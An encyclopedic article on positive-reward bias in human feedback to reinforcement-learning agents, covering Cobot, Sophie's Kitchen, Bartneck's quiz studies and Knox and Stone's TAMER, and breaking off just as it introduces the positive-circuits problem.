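# Positive-reward bias in human feedback to reinforcement-learning robots

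## Training a robot by reward: the ideas and the practice before 2006

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it learns to act in ways that increase the total. Usually a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. From the late 1990s, some researchers and game designers instead had a person watch a robot or simulated character and send it a positive number for approval or a negative one for disapproval. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this interactive shaping. Its appeal is that the person needs no programming skill, only an idea of what the robot should do.

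The person who rewards the robot is called the trainer, and the signal is called human reward. The term includes punishment, because rewards in this field can be negative. Since 2006, experimenters have found that trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward, even while the learner performs badly, a tendency called positive-reward bias. How much harm it does depends on how the learner uses the rewards, so this section explains that arithmetic first.

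### States, actions and return

A robot might have to walk across a room to a door. At each step it is in some state (here, its position) and takes one of a few actions, such as forward, back, left or right. The action brings a reward and moves the robot to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Learning means changing the policy so that the robot receives more reward.

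More over what stretch of time, though? The standard answer is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with each one shrunk according to how far off it lies. If r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one and so on, the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the robot had the correct values for the best policy, it could simply take the highest-valued action in every state.

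Suppose the robot gets +1 now, nothing for the next nine steps, and +10 on the step after that. The return depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Worth of the +1 now | Worth of the +10, ten steps away | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.04 | 10.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

At γ = 0.75 the large reward is worth less than the small one, so a robot choosing between them would take the +1. At γ = 0.99 it would wait for the large reward. Researchers call a learner myopic if its γ is at or near 0, and non-myopic if its γ is near 1.

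How much the discount factor γ reduces a reward over a given time depends on the length of a step. Knox and Stone mention a 2011 system with a high γ of 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds. A reward one second ahead was therefore 200 steps away and counted for about 13% of its full value.

When a programmer writes the reward, γ is rarely below 0.9, because a far-sighted learner can work from a very simple reward, such as 0 for the step that reaches the door and −1 for every other step. With γ = 1, the return is minus the number of steps before the last, so the best policy is the shortest path. If somebody puts a table in the way, the learner can still find another route to the door with the same reward. With γ = 0, the reward has to pick out the right action in every state, which Knox and Stone describe as forcing the trainer to micromanage. But the learning problem is much easier,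 since the program only has to predict the immediate reward.

### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

A task that has an end is called episodic, and each attempt at it is an episode. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. If touching the door ends the robot's attempt, the door is an absorbing state. Someone carries the robot back to the start and a new episode begins, but rewards earned in it do not count towards the previous one. The sum of rewards for an episode stops at the door, as if the robot stayed there forever and received zero reward.

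A continuing task has no such end. In the continuing version of this exercise, the robot goes from the door back to the start and the sum of rewards continues, so reward from the second crossing counts, after discounting, towards the value of the step that completed the first. The room is the same in both versions, and the designer of the learning program is free to choose whether the sum stops at the door.

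The effect of this choice depends on the discount factor γ. A robot that gets +1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 4 at γ = 0.75 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the sum grows without limit, and comparing policies by their return stops making sense. Continuing tasks with a discounted return therefore need γ below 1. An episodic task can do without discounting if its episodes always end.

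### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of each action from experience, without a map of the room. The first study of how people reward a robot used it. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the program adjusts one entry in its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\bigr]$$

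The bracket is a new estimate of the return, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. If α = 0.3, γ = 0.75, the old entry is 0, the reward is 1 and the best next value is 2, the new entry is 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 2) = 0.75. Over many repetitions, the value of a distant reward spreads backwards, step by step, to the actions that lead to it.

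Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries in a Q-learning table converge to the correct values under five conditions. The program must keep a separate entry for each pair of state and action, and it must keep trying every action in every state without limit. The rewards must be bounded, the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, and the average reward for an action must depend only on the state and the action. A programmer's reward rule meets this last condition almost by construction, but a person who gets bored violates it because their rewards for the same action in the same state change over time.

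They also sketched the proof for γ = 1 in tasks with absorbing goal states, where the certainty of eventually reaching the goal takes the place of discounting. Their argument assumes that from any state, whatever actions the learner takes, it has some chance of reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps. A robot that can pace up and down the carpet indefinitely does not satisfy this assumption. That hardly matters when the reward is −1 per step, because pacing keeps lowering the robot's total reward, but it might matter with other rewards.

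### A person in place of the reward rule

To let a person train the robot, the designer replaces the reward rule with an input device. Knox and Stone used a keyboard in their experiments, with one key for +1 and another for −1. They told trainers that faster pressing meant stronger feedback but did not tell them the numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had people drag a mouse up or down to set any value between −1 and 1. Other designers have used spoken feedback, which the program has to turn into a number. With any device, the learner receives a number with a time attached.

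People take a moment to react, so a robot that acts every second or so may already be doing something else when the praise for its last action arrives. One remedy is to spread each signal over several recent steps, in proportion to how likely each step is to have prompted it. If the steps are minutes apart, the designer can credit the whole signal to the latest action.

By 2006, a small number of such systems existed. Thomaz and colleagues list, among others, Virtual Petz (1998), a game with lifelike dogs and cats; the animated characters of Bruce Blumberg's group; a robot that Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues taught by clicker training, a method borrowed from animal trainers; and Cobot, whose trainers were by far the most unruly.

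### Cobot

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Users moved between rooms, talked, and typed verbs to act out gestures. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. At first it spoke only when someone addressed it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot* how they then used reinforcement learning to let it speak unprompted and learn from users what was worth saying.

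Cobot had nine actions. It could stay silent, open a topic of conversation in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. The other two actions started a "roll call", a local word game in which one person announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot chose an action every few minutes, and any feedback that arrived before the next choice counted toward that action. The learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier states and actions.

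Cobot's users could type a reward or punish command at any time. Some gestures people already used on one another also counted, such as a hug as a reward and a spank as a punishment, but these were weaker than the explicit commands. Cobot learned a separate set of values for each user and mixed the resulting policies according to who was in the room. The designers did this because tastes differ, because they wanted Cobot to learn faster from very little data, and because they expected a few enthusiasts to supply most of the training and did not want them to control its behavior for everyone.

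As the researchers had expected, some enthusiasts gave far more feedback than most users. Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. An event was an action that drew feedback. Several commands in response to one action counted as a single event, and their values were summed. A single hug counted as an event worth less than 1. By this count, about one action in twenty drew a response. Of the 254 users, 218 produced 20 events or fewer. One, whom the researchers call User M, produced 594, with a total absolute value of 607.63.

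Cobot clearly learned User M's preference for roll calls. Its policy for M chose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for picking among the nine actions at random, and its behaviour shifted strongly toward roll calls when M entered the room. User S, another regular, preferred remarks about the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for S chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 at random. A few other users had preferences that varied with the situation, such as one who disliked roll calls mainly when there had just been several. For the great majority, the learned policy stayed close to random, probably because they had given so little feedback. The evidence of success therefore comes from a handful of people, in a setting that nobody could recreate for a second trial.

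The average reward went down. In most reinforcement learning that would mean failure, but Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that users' tastes changed, so a joke that amused them in May could irritate them by August. The second is that users gave less feedback once they were satisfied. M and S both gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, although Cobot was by then doing what they liked. The learning algorithm could not distinguish their silence from indifference.

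Cobot's task and discount factor both matter for comparison with later work. The task was a continuing one because conversation in the Living Room had no goal state. The discount factor was 0.7, which Knox and Stone learned by writing to Isbell. A reward three actions ahead therefore counted for about a third of its value, which is fairly heavy discounting by the standards of the field.

### The assumption behind these systems

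Thomaz and colleagues observed that most of this early work treated the number from a person as just another reward from the environment, and assumed that people would send the numbers the algorithm expected. This approach was convenient because the mathematics of reinforcement learning is the same wherever a reward comes from. A designer can replace a programmed reward rule with rewards that a person enters at a keyboard and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

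*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), an earlier account of the Cobot experiment, had already noted that the setting violated several standard assumptions, including the assumption that rewards follow a fixed pattern over time. The problems it described were changes in people's feedback over time and a lack of feedback. A separate problem is that people's praise and blame may not balance around zero, as a programmer's rewards can be designed to do. This directly affects a learner that adds up its rewards.

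Knox and Stone later distinguished the learning objective from the task objective. The learning objective is the quantity the program tries to maximise, such as the discounted sum of future human reward. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, which the program can learn about only through the reward. The two can also differ when a programmer writes the reward, but the programmer can inspect the rule and repair it. A trainer gives whatever reward seems right at the moment and usually knows nothing about the discount factor, γ.

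Their example is a trainer who wants a robot to come to her. She rewards every action consistent with coming to her and withholds reward for the rest. The task objective is for the robot to reach her. If the learning objective is to maximise the sum of future reward, reaching her matters only to the extent that it adds to that sum, and in some settings a robot that maximises the sum will typically do the task badly.

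## Sophie's Kitchen and the search for a cause, 2006 to 2008

Thomaz and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen to find out what rewards people actually send a learner, because that affects whether the learner is misled.

### The game and its players

Sophie is a simulated robot that has to learn to bake a cake. It stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and baking tray all start on the shelf. Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another one. It can hold only one object at a time, so even a perfect run involves a lot of fetching. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

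Sophie learned by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.75, which is heavy discounting for such a long task. One successful sequence in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's (2006) doctoral thesis on the project, takes 28 actions. A reward of 1 for the last action is worth about 0.0004 at the first, so in practice Sophie depended on the rewards the trainer gave along the way.

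The task was episodic. Each attempt ended with a finished cake or a "disaster", such as putting the eggs in the oven, and Sophie then started again with everything back on the shelf. The program itself gave a positive reward for a cake and −1 for a disaster. It also gave a penalty of 0.04 for every step short of the goal, to encourage short sequences, as Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) explain in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an early report of the experiment that has the same title as the thesis. At γ = 0.75, an endless run of these penalties adds up to only −0.16, so one mild click of +0.2 from the trainer outweighs it.

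Sophie kept acting while the trainer set a reward between −1 and 1. If the trainer gave several rewards during one step, the learner used only the latest.

In the written instructions, the experimenters called the feedback "messages" and avoided the words "reward" and "punishment". Players dragged the mouse up to make a box greener for a positive message, or down to make it redder for a negative one. Releasing the button sent the box's colour and size to Sophie. Players could not tell Sophie what to do. They could click on an object to make the message about that object, as if to say "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about", but the learner treated these messages like all the others because the researchers only wanted to see how people would use them. The experimenters also told players that Sophie had "a mind of its own" and would begin by guessing.

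Eighteen people from the MIT campus took part. They rated their experience with machine learning at a mean of 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 7, which the researchers considered above average. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked, usually around half an hour, and then the experimenter tested whether it could bake the cake alone. All but one of the players succeeded in training it. Players earned more the better Sophie did, so they had a reason to send whatever they thought would teach best. (The thesis gives the pay as $5 plus up to $10 more, and the conference paper gives it as $5 to $10 in all.)

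### Seven rewards in ten

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first attributed this to Sophie's progress, since a robot that improves earns more praise. They then looked at the first quarter of each session, when Sophie was still far from baking a cake, and found that most players already gave more positive than negative rewards. They show this with a small bar chart for each player, but give no percentage for that quarter and no measure of how much the overall percentage varied between players.

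The first quarter of training matters because a surplus of praise that appeared only later would simply reflect the robot's success. If the surplus is present while the robot is still performing badly, trainers are, on balance, encouraging bad performance.

This evidence is a bit weaker than it looks because Sophie could do sensible things long before it could bake a cake. At the start of every attempt, it could turn left, turn right or pick up one of five objects. The task required all five objects, so picking up any of them could begin a successful attempt. A trainer who praised Sophie for picking up the flour was judging that action accurately. A robot acting at random goes wrong more often after the first move, but the researchers did not measure how often, so there is no way to compare the praise Sophie got with the praise it deserved.

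Actions that received no feedback complicate the comparison further. Players sent 0.77 rewards per action on average. Suppose a player matched that average and the 70% positive average over 100 actions, and never sent more than one reward for the same action. That player praised 54 actions, punished 23 and let 23 pass. If 54 of the actions were useful, the player may have praised exactly the right ones and left half of the useless ones unpunished. If only 30 were useful, the player praised at least 24 actions that did not deserve it. A learner would get very different lessons in these two cases, but the feedback would be 70% positive in both.

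The 69.8% figure is the share of rewards that were positive, regardless of size, but a learner adds up the sizes. Positive and negative rewards would cancel out if the average punishment were 2.3 times as large as the average positive reward. Players could have punished this heavily because they had a continuous scale. They probably did not, or at least nothing in the interviews suggests it, but the published figures do not show whether the average human reward was above zero.

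The experimenters told players that Sophie would automatically receive a negative message after a disaster, so anybody who had read this had little reason to punish the worst mistakes by hand. The game's log recorded human rewards separately from disasters, so the 69.8% probably doesn't include the automatic punishments. The program may therefore have already given some of the punishment that trainers seemed to withhold, especially early on, when disasters were presumably most frequent.

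The study also found that players gave more rewards per action as training went on, that many stopped sending object-specific messages once these seemed to have no effect, and that players used rewards to point Sophie towards what it should do next. Fifteen of the 18 players, for example, sent messages about the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, before Sophie had done anything useful with it. A positive message of that kind means roughly "pick this up", but it adds to the count of positive rewards just as approval does.

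The study still established that people are more likely to give positive than negative feedback when all situations are lumped together, which is how MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a later web summary of the project, describes the bias. The study did not establish how trainers treat a good action compared with a bad one.

### Encouragement, or punishment that seemed to do nothing

One of the two explanations Thomaz and colleagues offered is that players were encouraging Sophie, teaching as they ordinarily would and treating the robot as a social being that needed motivation. Players might have done this because they felt bad about punishing Sophie or because they believed that praise works better. The interviews support the second motive, since several players told the researchers that they expected Sophie to learn better from positive feedback. The researchers report no remarks about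 guilt.

The experimenters were struck that people behaved socially towards Sophie, although nobody had designed the robot's behaviour to bring this out. But the instructions did much to encourage this, and people might have treated an unnamed arrow on a grid less warmly. The experimenters gave the robot a woman's name, called it "she", credited it with a mind and supplied a friendly sentence for addressing it.

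The other explanation is that players stopped using punishment because Sophie seemed to ignore it. A punishment lowers one entry in Sophie's table, but this has no visible effect until Sophie returns to the same state, which can take a very long time in a kitchen with 10,000 states. Praise has no immediate effect either, but a robot that carries on after feedback looks as if it has understood praise and ignored punishment. Thomaz and Breazeal compared this to the object-specific messages, which players had stopped sending once they noticed that the messages made no difference.

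The timing counts against this explanation. If players began with a fair balance and gradually lost faith in punishment, their feedback should be more balanced in the first part of the session than in the rest, yet most players already favoured praise in the first quarter. This does not rule the explanation out, because a quarter of a half-hour session is seven or eight minutes, which is perhaps long enough to lose faith. Counts for each minute would help. The explanation also fits poorly with the rise in rewards per action. Players told the interviewers that they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, so they did not think Sophie ignored feedback in general. In the thesis chapter on the original study, Thomaz mentions only the encouragement explanation.

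The two explanations lead to different predictions. If trainers lack a way to encourage the robot, giving them one should reduce the excess praise in the ordinary reward. If they have stopped punishing because the robot does not react, they should punish more when it visibly reacts. The group planned a new version of the game to test each explanation.

### A separate channel for encouragement

To address the possibility that players were using rewards as encouragement, Thomaz and colleagues wanted to let them separate comments on the task ("That was good!") from general encouragement ("Doing good Sophie!"). Thomaz and Breazeal had already added a channel for this to the game by the time of their early report, but the learner still treated its signals as ordinary rewards. At that stage, the channel could show what players meant by their praise but could not change how the praise affected Sophie's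 values.

Thomaz and Breazeal published the result in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2008. In a short online summary of that article, MacQuarrie (2012) describes an experiment in which players could reward the robot directly, rather than the general environment. This "evened out" the amounts of positive and negative reward. The experiment appears to be the planned test of the encouragement channel, with a click on Sophie serving as the pat on the back.

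If so, it is the best evidence from these years for the encouragement explanation. Its strength is hard to judge from MacQuarrie's summary, which has no figures, so "evened out" could mean anything from a small shift to a perfect balance. It is also unclear which rewards were counted. If the count covers only ordinary feedback, then players moved their surplus praise to the new channel, as the encouragement explanation predicts. If it covers both channels together, players must have changed their total balance of praise and criticism, which would need another explanation. Perhaps being told that encouragement had its own place made them more willing to use the main channel for criticism.

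In either case, designers have the same practical reason to collect encouragement separately. The program can show it to the robot's audience, or make the robot smile, without including it in the return.

### A robot that takes back its last action

The researchers tested the ignored-punishment explanation with a version of Sophie that reacted to punishment at once. If the trainer's last reward was below −0.25 and the last action had an opposite, Sophie did the opposite next. For example, it put the eggs down if it was punished for picking them up, and turned right if it was punished for turning left. Using one object on another had no opposite, because actions such as adding flour to a batter can't be undone. Punishment still lowered the action's value in Sophie's table as usual, so a negative reward now had two effects and a positive reward had only one.

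Thomaz ran this experiment online with 97 volunteers. To keep it short she removed the bowl and the spoon, so that Sophie only had to put the eggs and flour in the tray and the tray in the oven, and people needed 5 to 15 minutes where the original players had needed about 30. She replaced the payment with a raffle for $100 at Amazon, because she was worried that people would play repeatedly for money. The website assigned each volunteer at random to a version of the game, and Thomaz compared trainers who had the ordinary Sophie with trainers whose Sophie could undo its actions:

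| Average per trainer | Ordinary Sophie | Sophie with undo | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts during training | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% | < 0.001 |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.87 | −40% | < 0.001 |
| Actions before the first cake | 208.86 | 164.93 | −21% | 0.01 |
| Actions in the whole training session | 255.68 | 224.2 | −12% | 0.095 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | −13% | 0.01 |

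The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large, in the direction Thomaz expected, if the undo response had no effect. The reduction in total actions misses the usual 0.05 threshold, so it could be chance. The other improvements meet the threshold, and the drop in failures is large. Thomaz points out that fewer failures would matter most for physical robots, which can break.

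Undo worked as engineering, but it tells us very little about why people give so much praise. A robot that steps back after each negative reward will get into trouble less often even if its trainers send exactly the same rewards as before. Testing the explanation requires comparing the share of positive rewards in the two groups. Thomaz and colleagues had this in mind when they planned the experiment, since they wrote that undo "could balance the amount of positive and negative rewards seen". But the balance of rewards is not among the five measures in the table, which are the ones Thomaz reports for the comparison. According to MacQuarrie, the 2008 article added that undo helped participants feel that their negative rewards were not being ignored. This is encouraging because it means undo removed some of the supposed cause, but MacQuarrie does not report whether people then punished more.

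Even that comparison would have to account for the number of mistakes, because a robot with undo makes fewer of them and so gives its trainers fewer occasions to punish it. Trainers could become more willing to punish each mistake and still give a smaller share of negative rewards. It would be more useful to compare the chance that a trainer punishes a given mistake with the chance that the same trainer praises a given success.

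### Two meanings of "no"

Reinforcement learning normally treats reward as symmetrical, so that −1 is the opposite of +1, but Thomaz argued from the group's work on punishment that people use the two signs differently. In her account, praise means that the last action was good, while criticism means both that the last action was bad and that the present situation is bad and should be fixed. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, a 2007 conference paper by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, presented this as the idea that negative feedback concerns both the past and what the trainer wants to happen next. The undo response was one way of acting on this idea, and Leonardo was the other.

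The Media Lab and Stan Winston Studios together built Leonardo, a furry-eared humanoid robot with 65 degrees of freedom, for social interaction. It learned small tasks, such as turning on a row of buttons, by talking with a person. It kept a set of hypotheses about the goal and estimated how likely each one was after each example. When asked to do the task, it acted on the most likely hypothesis. If its confidence was below 0.5, it looked back and forth between the teacher and the object as it worked. When it finished, it leaned forward with its ears up and waited for feedback.

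If the teacher said "good", Leonardo treated the task as complete and gave the hypothesis more weight. If the teacher said "not quite", Leonardo waited for help. For example, if it had switched on two of three buttons, the teacher would tell it to press the third. Leonardo would then store the whole sequence, including its own actions and the correction, as a new example of the task done properly. It added any new hypotheses that fitted this example and raised the weight of the existing ones that did.

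Sophie responded to criticism by going back a step, while Leonardo continued from where it was with the teacher's help. Thomaz thought that a good learner would need both responses. Going back suits a robot that is exploring by itself, and waiting for help suits one with an attentive teacher. She also cited brain research in which positive and negative feedback activated different sides of the amygdala, but added that this finding alone is not enough to design a learning program.

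The claim about meaning is plausible, and undo shows that acting on it can help, but it does not follow from the 69.8% figure. People could praise more often than they criticize and still mean exact opposites by the two. An asymmetry in meaning could also exist without one in frequency. Thomaz tends to conflate the two. For example, she writes that people "clearly" have asymmetric intentions right after describing the imbalance in numbers.

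The distinction changes how positive-reward bias affects each learner. Sophie's undo response gives punishment an added effect, but surplus praise still raises the values in Sophie's table, and a trainer who is too kind to punish never triggers undo. Leonardo does not add up rewards, so it avoids the inflated values. But if a soft-hearted teacher says "good" after a poor attempt, Leonardo becomes more confident in a wrong idea of the task. Researchers later developed more fully the idea that praise is a message to interpret, with a meaning that need not match its numerical value.

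### Praise for a robot dog

If trainers are generous because they see the robot as a social partner, the imbalance should also appear outside Sophie's Kitchen. In *The carrot and the stick*, Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008) studied praise and punishment in a quiz tournament where each person teamed up with a partner. The questions were very easy for a human, such as naming an object in a picture or counting several objects. Players could give their partner plus points for a correct answer or minus points for a wrong one, and they chose how many. The experimenters set the partner to get either 20% or 40% of its answers wrong.

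This design fixes the main defect in the Sophie count because the experimenters knew how many answers deserved praise. They divided the number of times a player praised by the number of chances to do so, and did the same for punishment. In 20 questions, a partner with a 20% error rate gives the player 16 chances to praise and 4 to punish, and one with a 40% error rate gives 12 and 8. An even-handed player who responded to every answer at both error rates would praise 28 times and punish 12 times. Without the correction, that player's feedback would count as 70% positive, almost exactly the Sophie figure, despite having no bias. Sophie's actions in the first quarter were surely not 70% correct, so this does not explain the MIT result, but a raw percentage means little without a record of what the robot did.

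In the first study, 12 people played with a human, a computer and three robots, which were shown only in photographs. The robots were AIBO, Sony's robot dog; Tron-X, a machine-like humanoid; and PKD, a very human-looking android. Overall, the differences between partners were not statistically significant. In some pairwise comparisons, players punished AIBO less often than the human or the computer, and a few said they found it "very cute" and did not want to punish it. This reluctance is consistent with the encouragement explanation, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 12 people and a few pairwise tests.

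The second study had 25 players and only two kinds of partner, a human and AIBO. For some players the partner sat in the same room, back to back with them, and AIBO's motors were audible as it moved. For others the partner was elsewhere, but the partner's location made no difference. Players praised AIBO more often than the human for equally good performance (p = 0.014), and they punished the two about equally. They also seemed unaware that they praised AIBO more, since their guesses of how often they had given praise were lower for AIBO than for the human.

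Bartneck and colleagues found that players praised robot partners more than human ones. They did not statistically test whether players were more willing to praise a correct answer than to punish a wrong one, which is what a positive-reward bias would mean in this game. The result is compatible with such a bias but does not replicate it.

Their explanation differs from both of the MIT group's. They think players expected little of AIBO and were pleasantly surprised. Players were more satisfied with AIBO's performance than with the human's (p = 0.036), although both made the same share of mistakes, and counting apples correctly is more impressive for a toy dog than for an adult. Sophie's trainers could have reacted similarly. A player who watches Sophie act at random may be delighted when it finally picks up the spoon, and praise the action for being better than expected. That would produce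 excess praise early in training even if players felt neither pity nor disappointment at being ignored. Nobody tested this idea on Sophie's trainers.

Bartneck and colleagues advised designers of adaptive robots to pay more attention to praise than to punishment, because only praise changed with the partner. Thomaz had instead added mechanisms for punishment. The two approaches are hard to compare because the quiz was not a training task. The experimenters had fixed the partner's error rate in advance, so the points could not teach it anything, and players did not know what effect, if any, their points would have. Only 5 of the 25 players said afterwards that they believed they had been playing with a real robot.

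## How surplus praise creates loops, 2009 to 2012

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, first built a learner on which surplus praise has little effect, then worked out why such praise could ruin other learners. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced the method, TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Sophie's program fed the trainer's rewards into Q-learning as if they came from the kitchen environment. TAMER instead learns to predict what the trainer will reward and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It ignores future rewards, which makes it fully myopic (γ = 0).

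### TAMER step by step

At every time step, TAMER collects the trainer's latest signal, divides the credit among recent actions, updates its reward model and picks the next action.

Dividing the credit is hardest when the agent acts quickly. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a simulated car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top of one. It acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to judge one action before the next begins. Knox and Stone therefore treated the trainer's reaction time as a probability distribution. For mountain car, they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Each step's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. If the trainer presses the key just as a step ends, the shares are:

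| Time of the step, before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.375 |

The latest action gets no credit because people can't react that fast. The method assumes that each signal is about a single action. Knox and Stone accepted that this assumption would sometimes be wrong but expected little harm, since several steps share the credit anyway. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so they could credit the whole signal to the last placement.

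The reward model predicts the human reward for an action in a state. In both tasks it was a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state and the action. Suppose the trainer presses the +1 key, and the model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the three credited steps in the table, from the latest to the earliest. Weighted by each step's share of the credit, these predictions add up to 0.2, so the error is 0.8. The program then changes the feature weights by a small fraction of this error, with the largest changes for features of the steps that got the most credit. Similar states have similar features, so the correction also affects predictions for states the trainer has never judged.

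The 2009 version of TAMER makes no correction when the trainer gives no feedback. The trainer might be looking elsewhere, or might have stopped because the agent is already good enough, and in either case treating the silence as a zero would teach the agent the wrong thing.

The agent predicts the human reward for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It never picks actions at random. If it chooses badly, the trainer punishes it until the prediction for that action drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries.

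Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 trained them on the mountain car task. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines a game on average. The other learning programs in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five lines or fewer at that stage, though some went on to clear hundreds of thousands after several thousand games. In mountain car, TAMER agents on average beat a conventional reinforcement learner tuned to perform well over the first three episodes. They also beat one tuned for 20 episodes during the first five, but the two were about level after that. TAMER learns very fast but, at least in Tetris, levels off well below the best programs.

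### Why immediate reward can be enough

A learner with no foresight can play Tetris, where a careless placement can make lines harder to clear many pieces later, or drive up a hill by first rolling away from it, because the trainer provides the foresight. Knox and Stone explain in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010) that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects and responds within a moment. A trainer who sees a piece cover a hole can punish the placement at once. A programmed reward for cleared lines would arrive much later, and the learner would have to work out which of many earlier placements had caused it.

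The trainer's signal is closer to the value of an action, Q(s, a), than to an ordinary reward, so a learner that adds up these signals counts the same future several times. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step that brings a robot nearer to a door. A direct route of three steps earns 3 and a winding route of six steps earns 6, although both reach the door once. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone considered this summing merely unnecessary, because the reward model alone is enough to choose an action. Three years later, they argued that it could prevent the agent from finishing its task.

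TAMER only has to rank the actions in each state correctly, so its behaviour doesn't change if a generous trainer adds the same amount to every reward. Generosity can still cause problems because TAMER's exploration depends on punishment. If the predictions for untried actions start at zero, as they did in mountain car, praise for a mediocre action raises its prediction above theirs, and the agent will probably repeat it. The method also has trouble when the trainer does not know the best action, or when an action's effects are hidden or slow to appear. Knox and Stone left hidden and slow effects to future work.

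### A recount of who praised more

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents in the mountain car experiment and 27 who had trained them in a later Tetris experiment. For each trainer, they compared the sum of all positive rewards with the sum of all negative ones. Positive reward was larger for 45 of the 46 trainers, and the two sums were equal for the other, who had trained a mountain car agent.

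The 69.8% figure from Sophie's Kitchen did not show whether the total human reward was above zero, but for nearly all of these trainers it was. The recount also shows how widespread the tendency was, which an average cannot. Knox and Stone report a similar result for the first quarter of the Sophie sessions, when 16 of the 18 players sent more positive than negative rewards.

Most of the 46 trainers had agents that became fairly good, and good agents deserve praise. The more informative cases are eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game. Many of these agents averaged less than one line, yet all eight trainers gave more positive reward than negative. If they were judging the agents by results, they should have given more negative reward than positive. Some of the praise may still have been accurate, since an agent that soon loses can make several sensible placements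 first, and nobody scored the individual placements.

The recount has two other limits. Knox and Stone report how many trainers gave a surplus but not how large it was. In addition, all 46 people trained agents with γ = 0, and trainers may adapt to the agent they are training, for example by praising it more if it responds quickly to praise.

### The low discount factors of earlier projects

Earlier projects had mostly avoided trouble with surplus praise, and their choice of discount factor, γ, is a plausible reason. Knox and Stone collected these values, some of them available only by email, and found that every project had discounted future reward more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning. The last column below gives the total discounted value, at the start, of receiving +1 at every step forever. This is roughly the number of steps ahead each learner could take into account.

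| System | Kind of task | γ | Value of +1 a step, forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, 2009 | Episodic | 0 | 1 |
| Cobot | Continuing | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Sophie's Kitchen | Episodic | 0.75 | 4 |
| Interactive learning with human guidance, 2011 | Continuing | 0.75 | 4 |
| Robot trained by voice, 2010 | Episodic | 0.9 | 10 |
| Robot taught by imitation and feedback, 2011 | Continuing | 0.9 | 10 |
| Controller for a powered prosthesis, 2011 | Continuing | 0.99 | 100 |

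The 2011 prosthesis controller used 5-millisecond steps, so its 100 steps lasted only half a second, making it short-sighted in practice.

According to Knox and Stone, nobody had noticed this pattern before. Their survey shows that the apparent success of learning from human reward came almost entirely from short-sighted learners. Anyone who replaced a programmed reward with a human one and kept the conventional γ of 1 for an episodic task would have been trying something new. The survey covers the values designers chose, not their reasons, so it can't show whether they had tried a higher γ and seen it fail.

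### The positive circuits problem

In many tasks an agent can return to a state it has already visited and repeat the same actions, as when a robot walks in a circle. An action that leaves the agent where it is, such as pushing against a wall, is a one-step loop. Knox and Stone call a loop a positive circuit if its rewards add up to more than zero, and they argue that trainers who mostly give positive reward are likely to create at least one.

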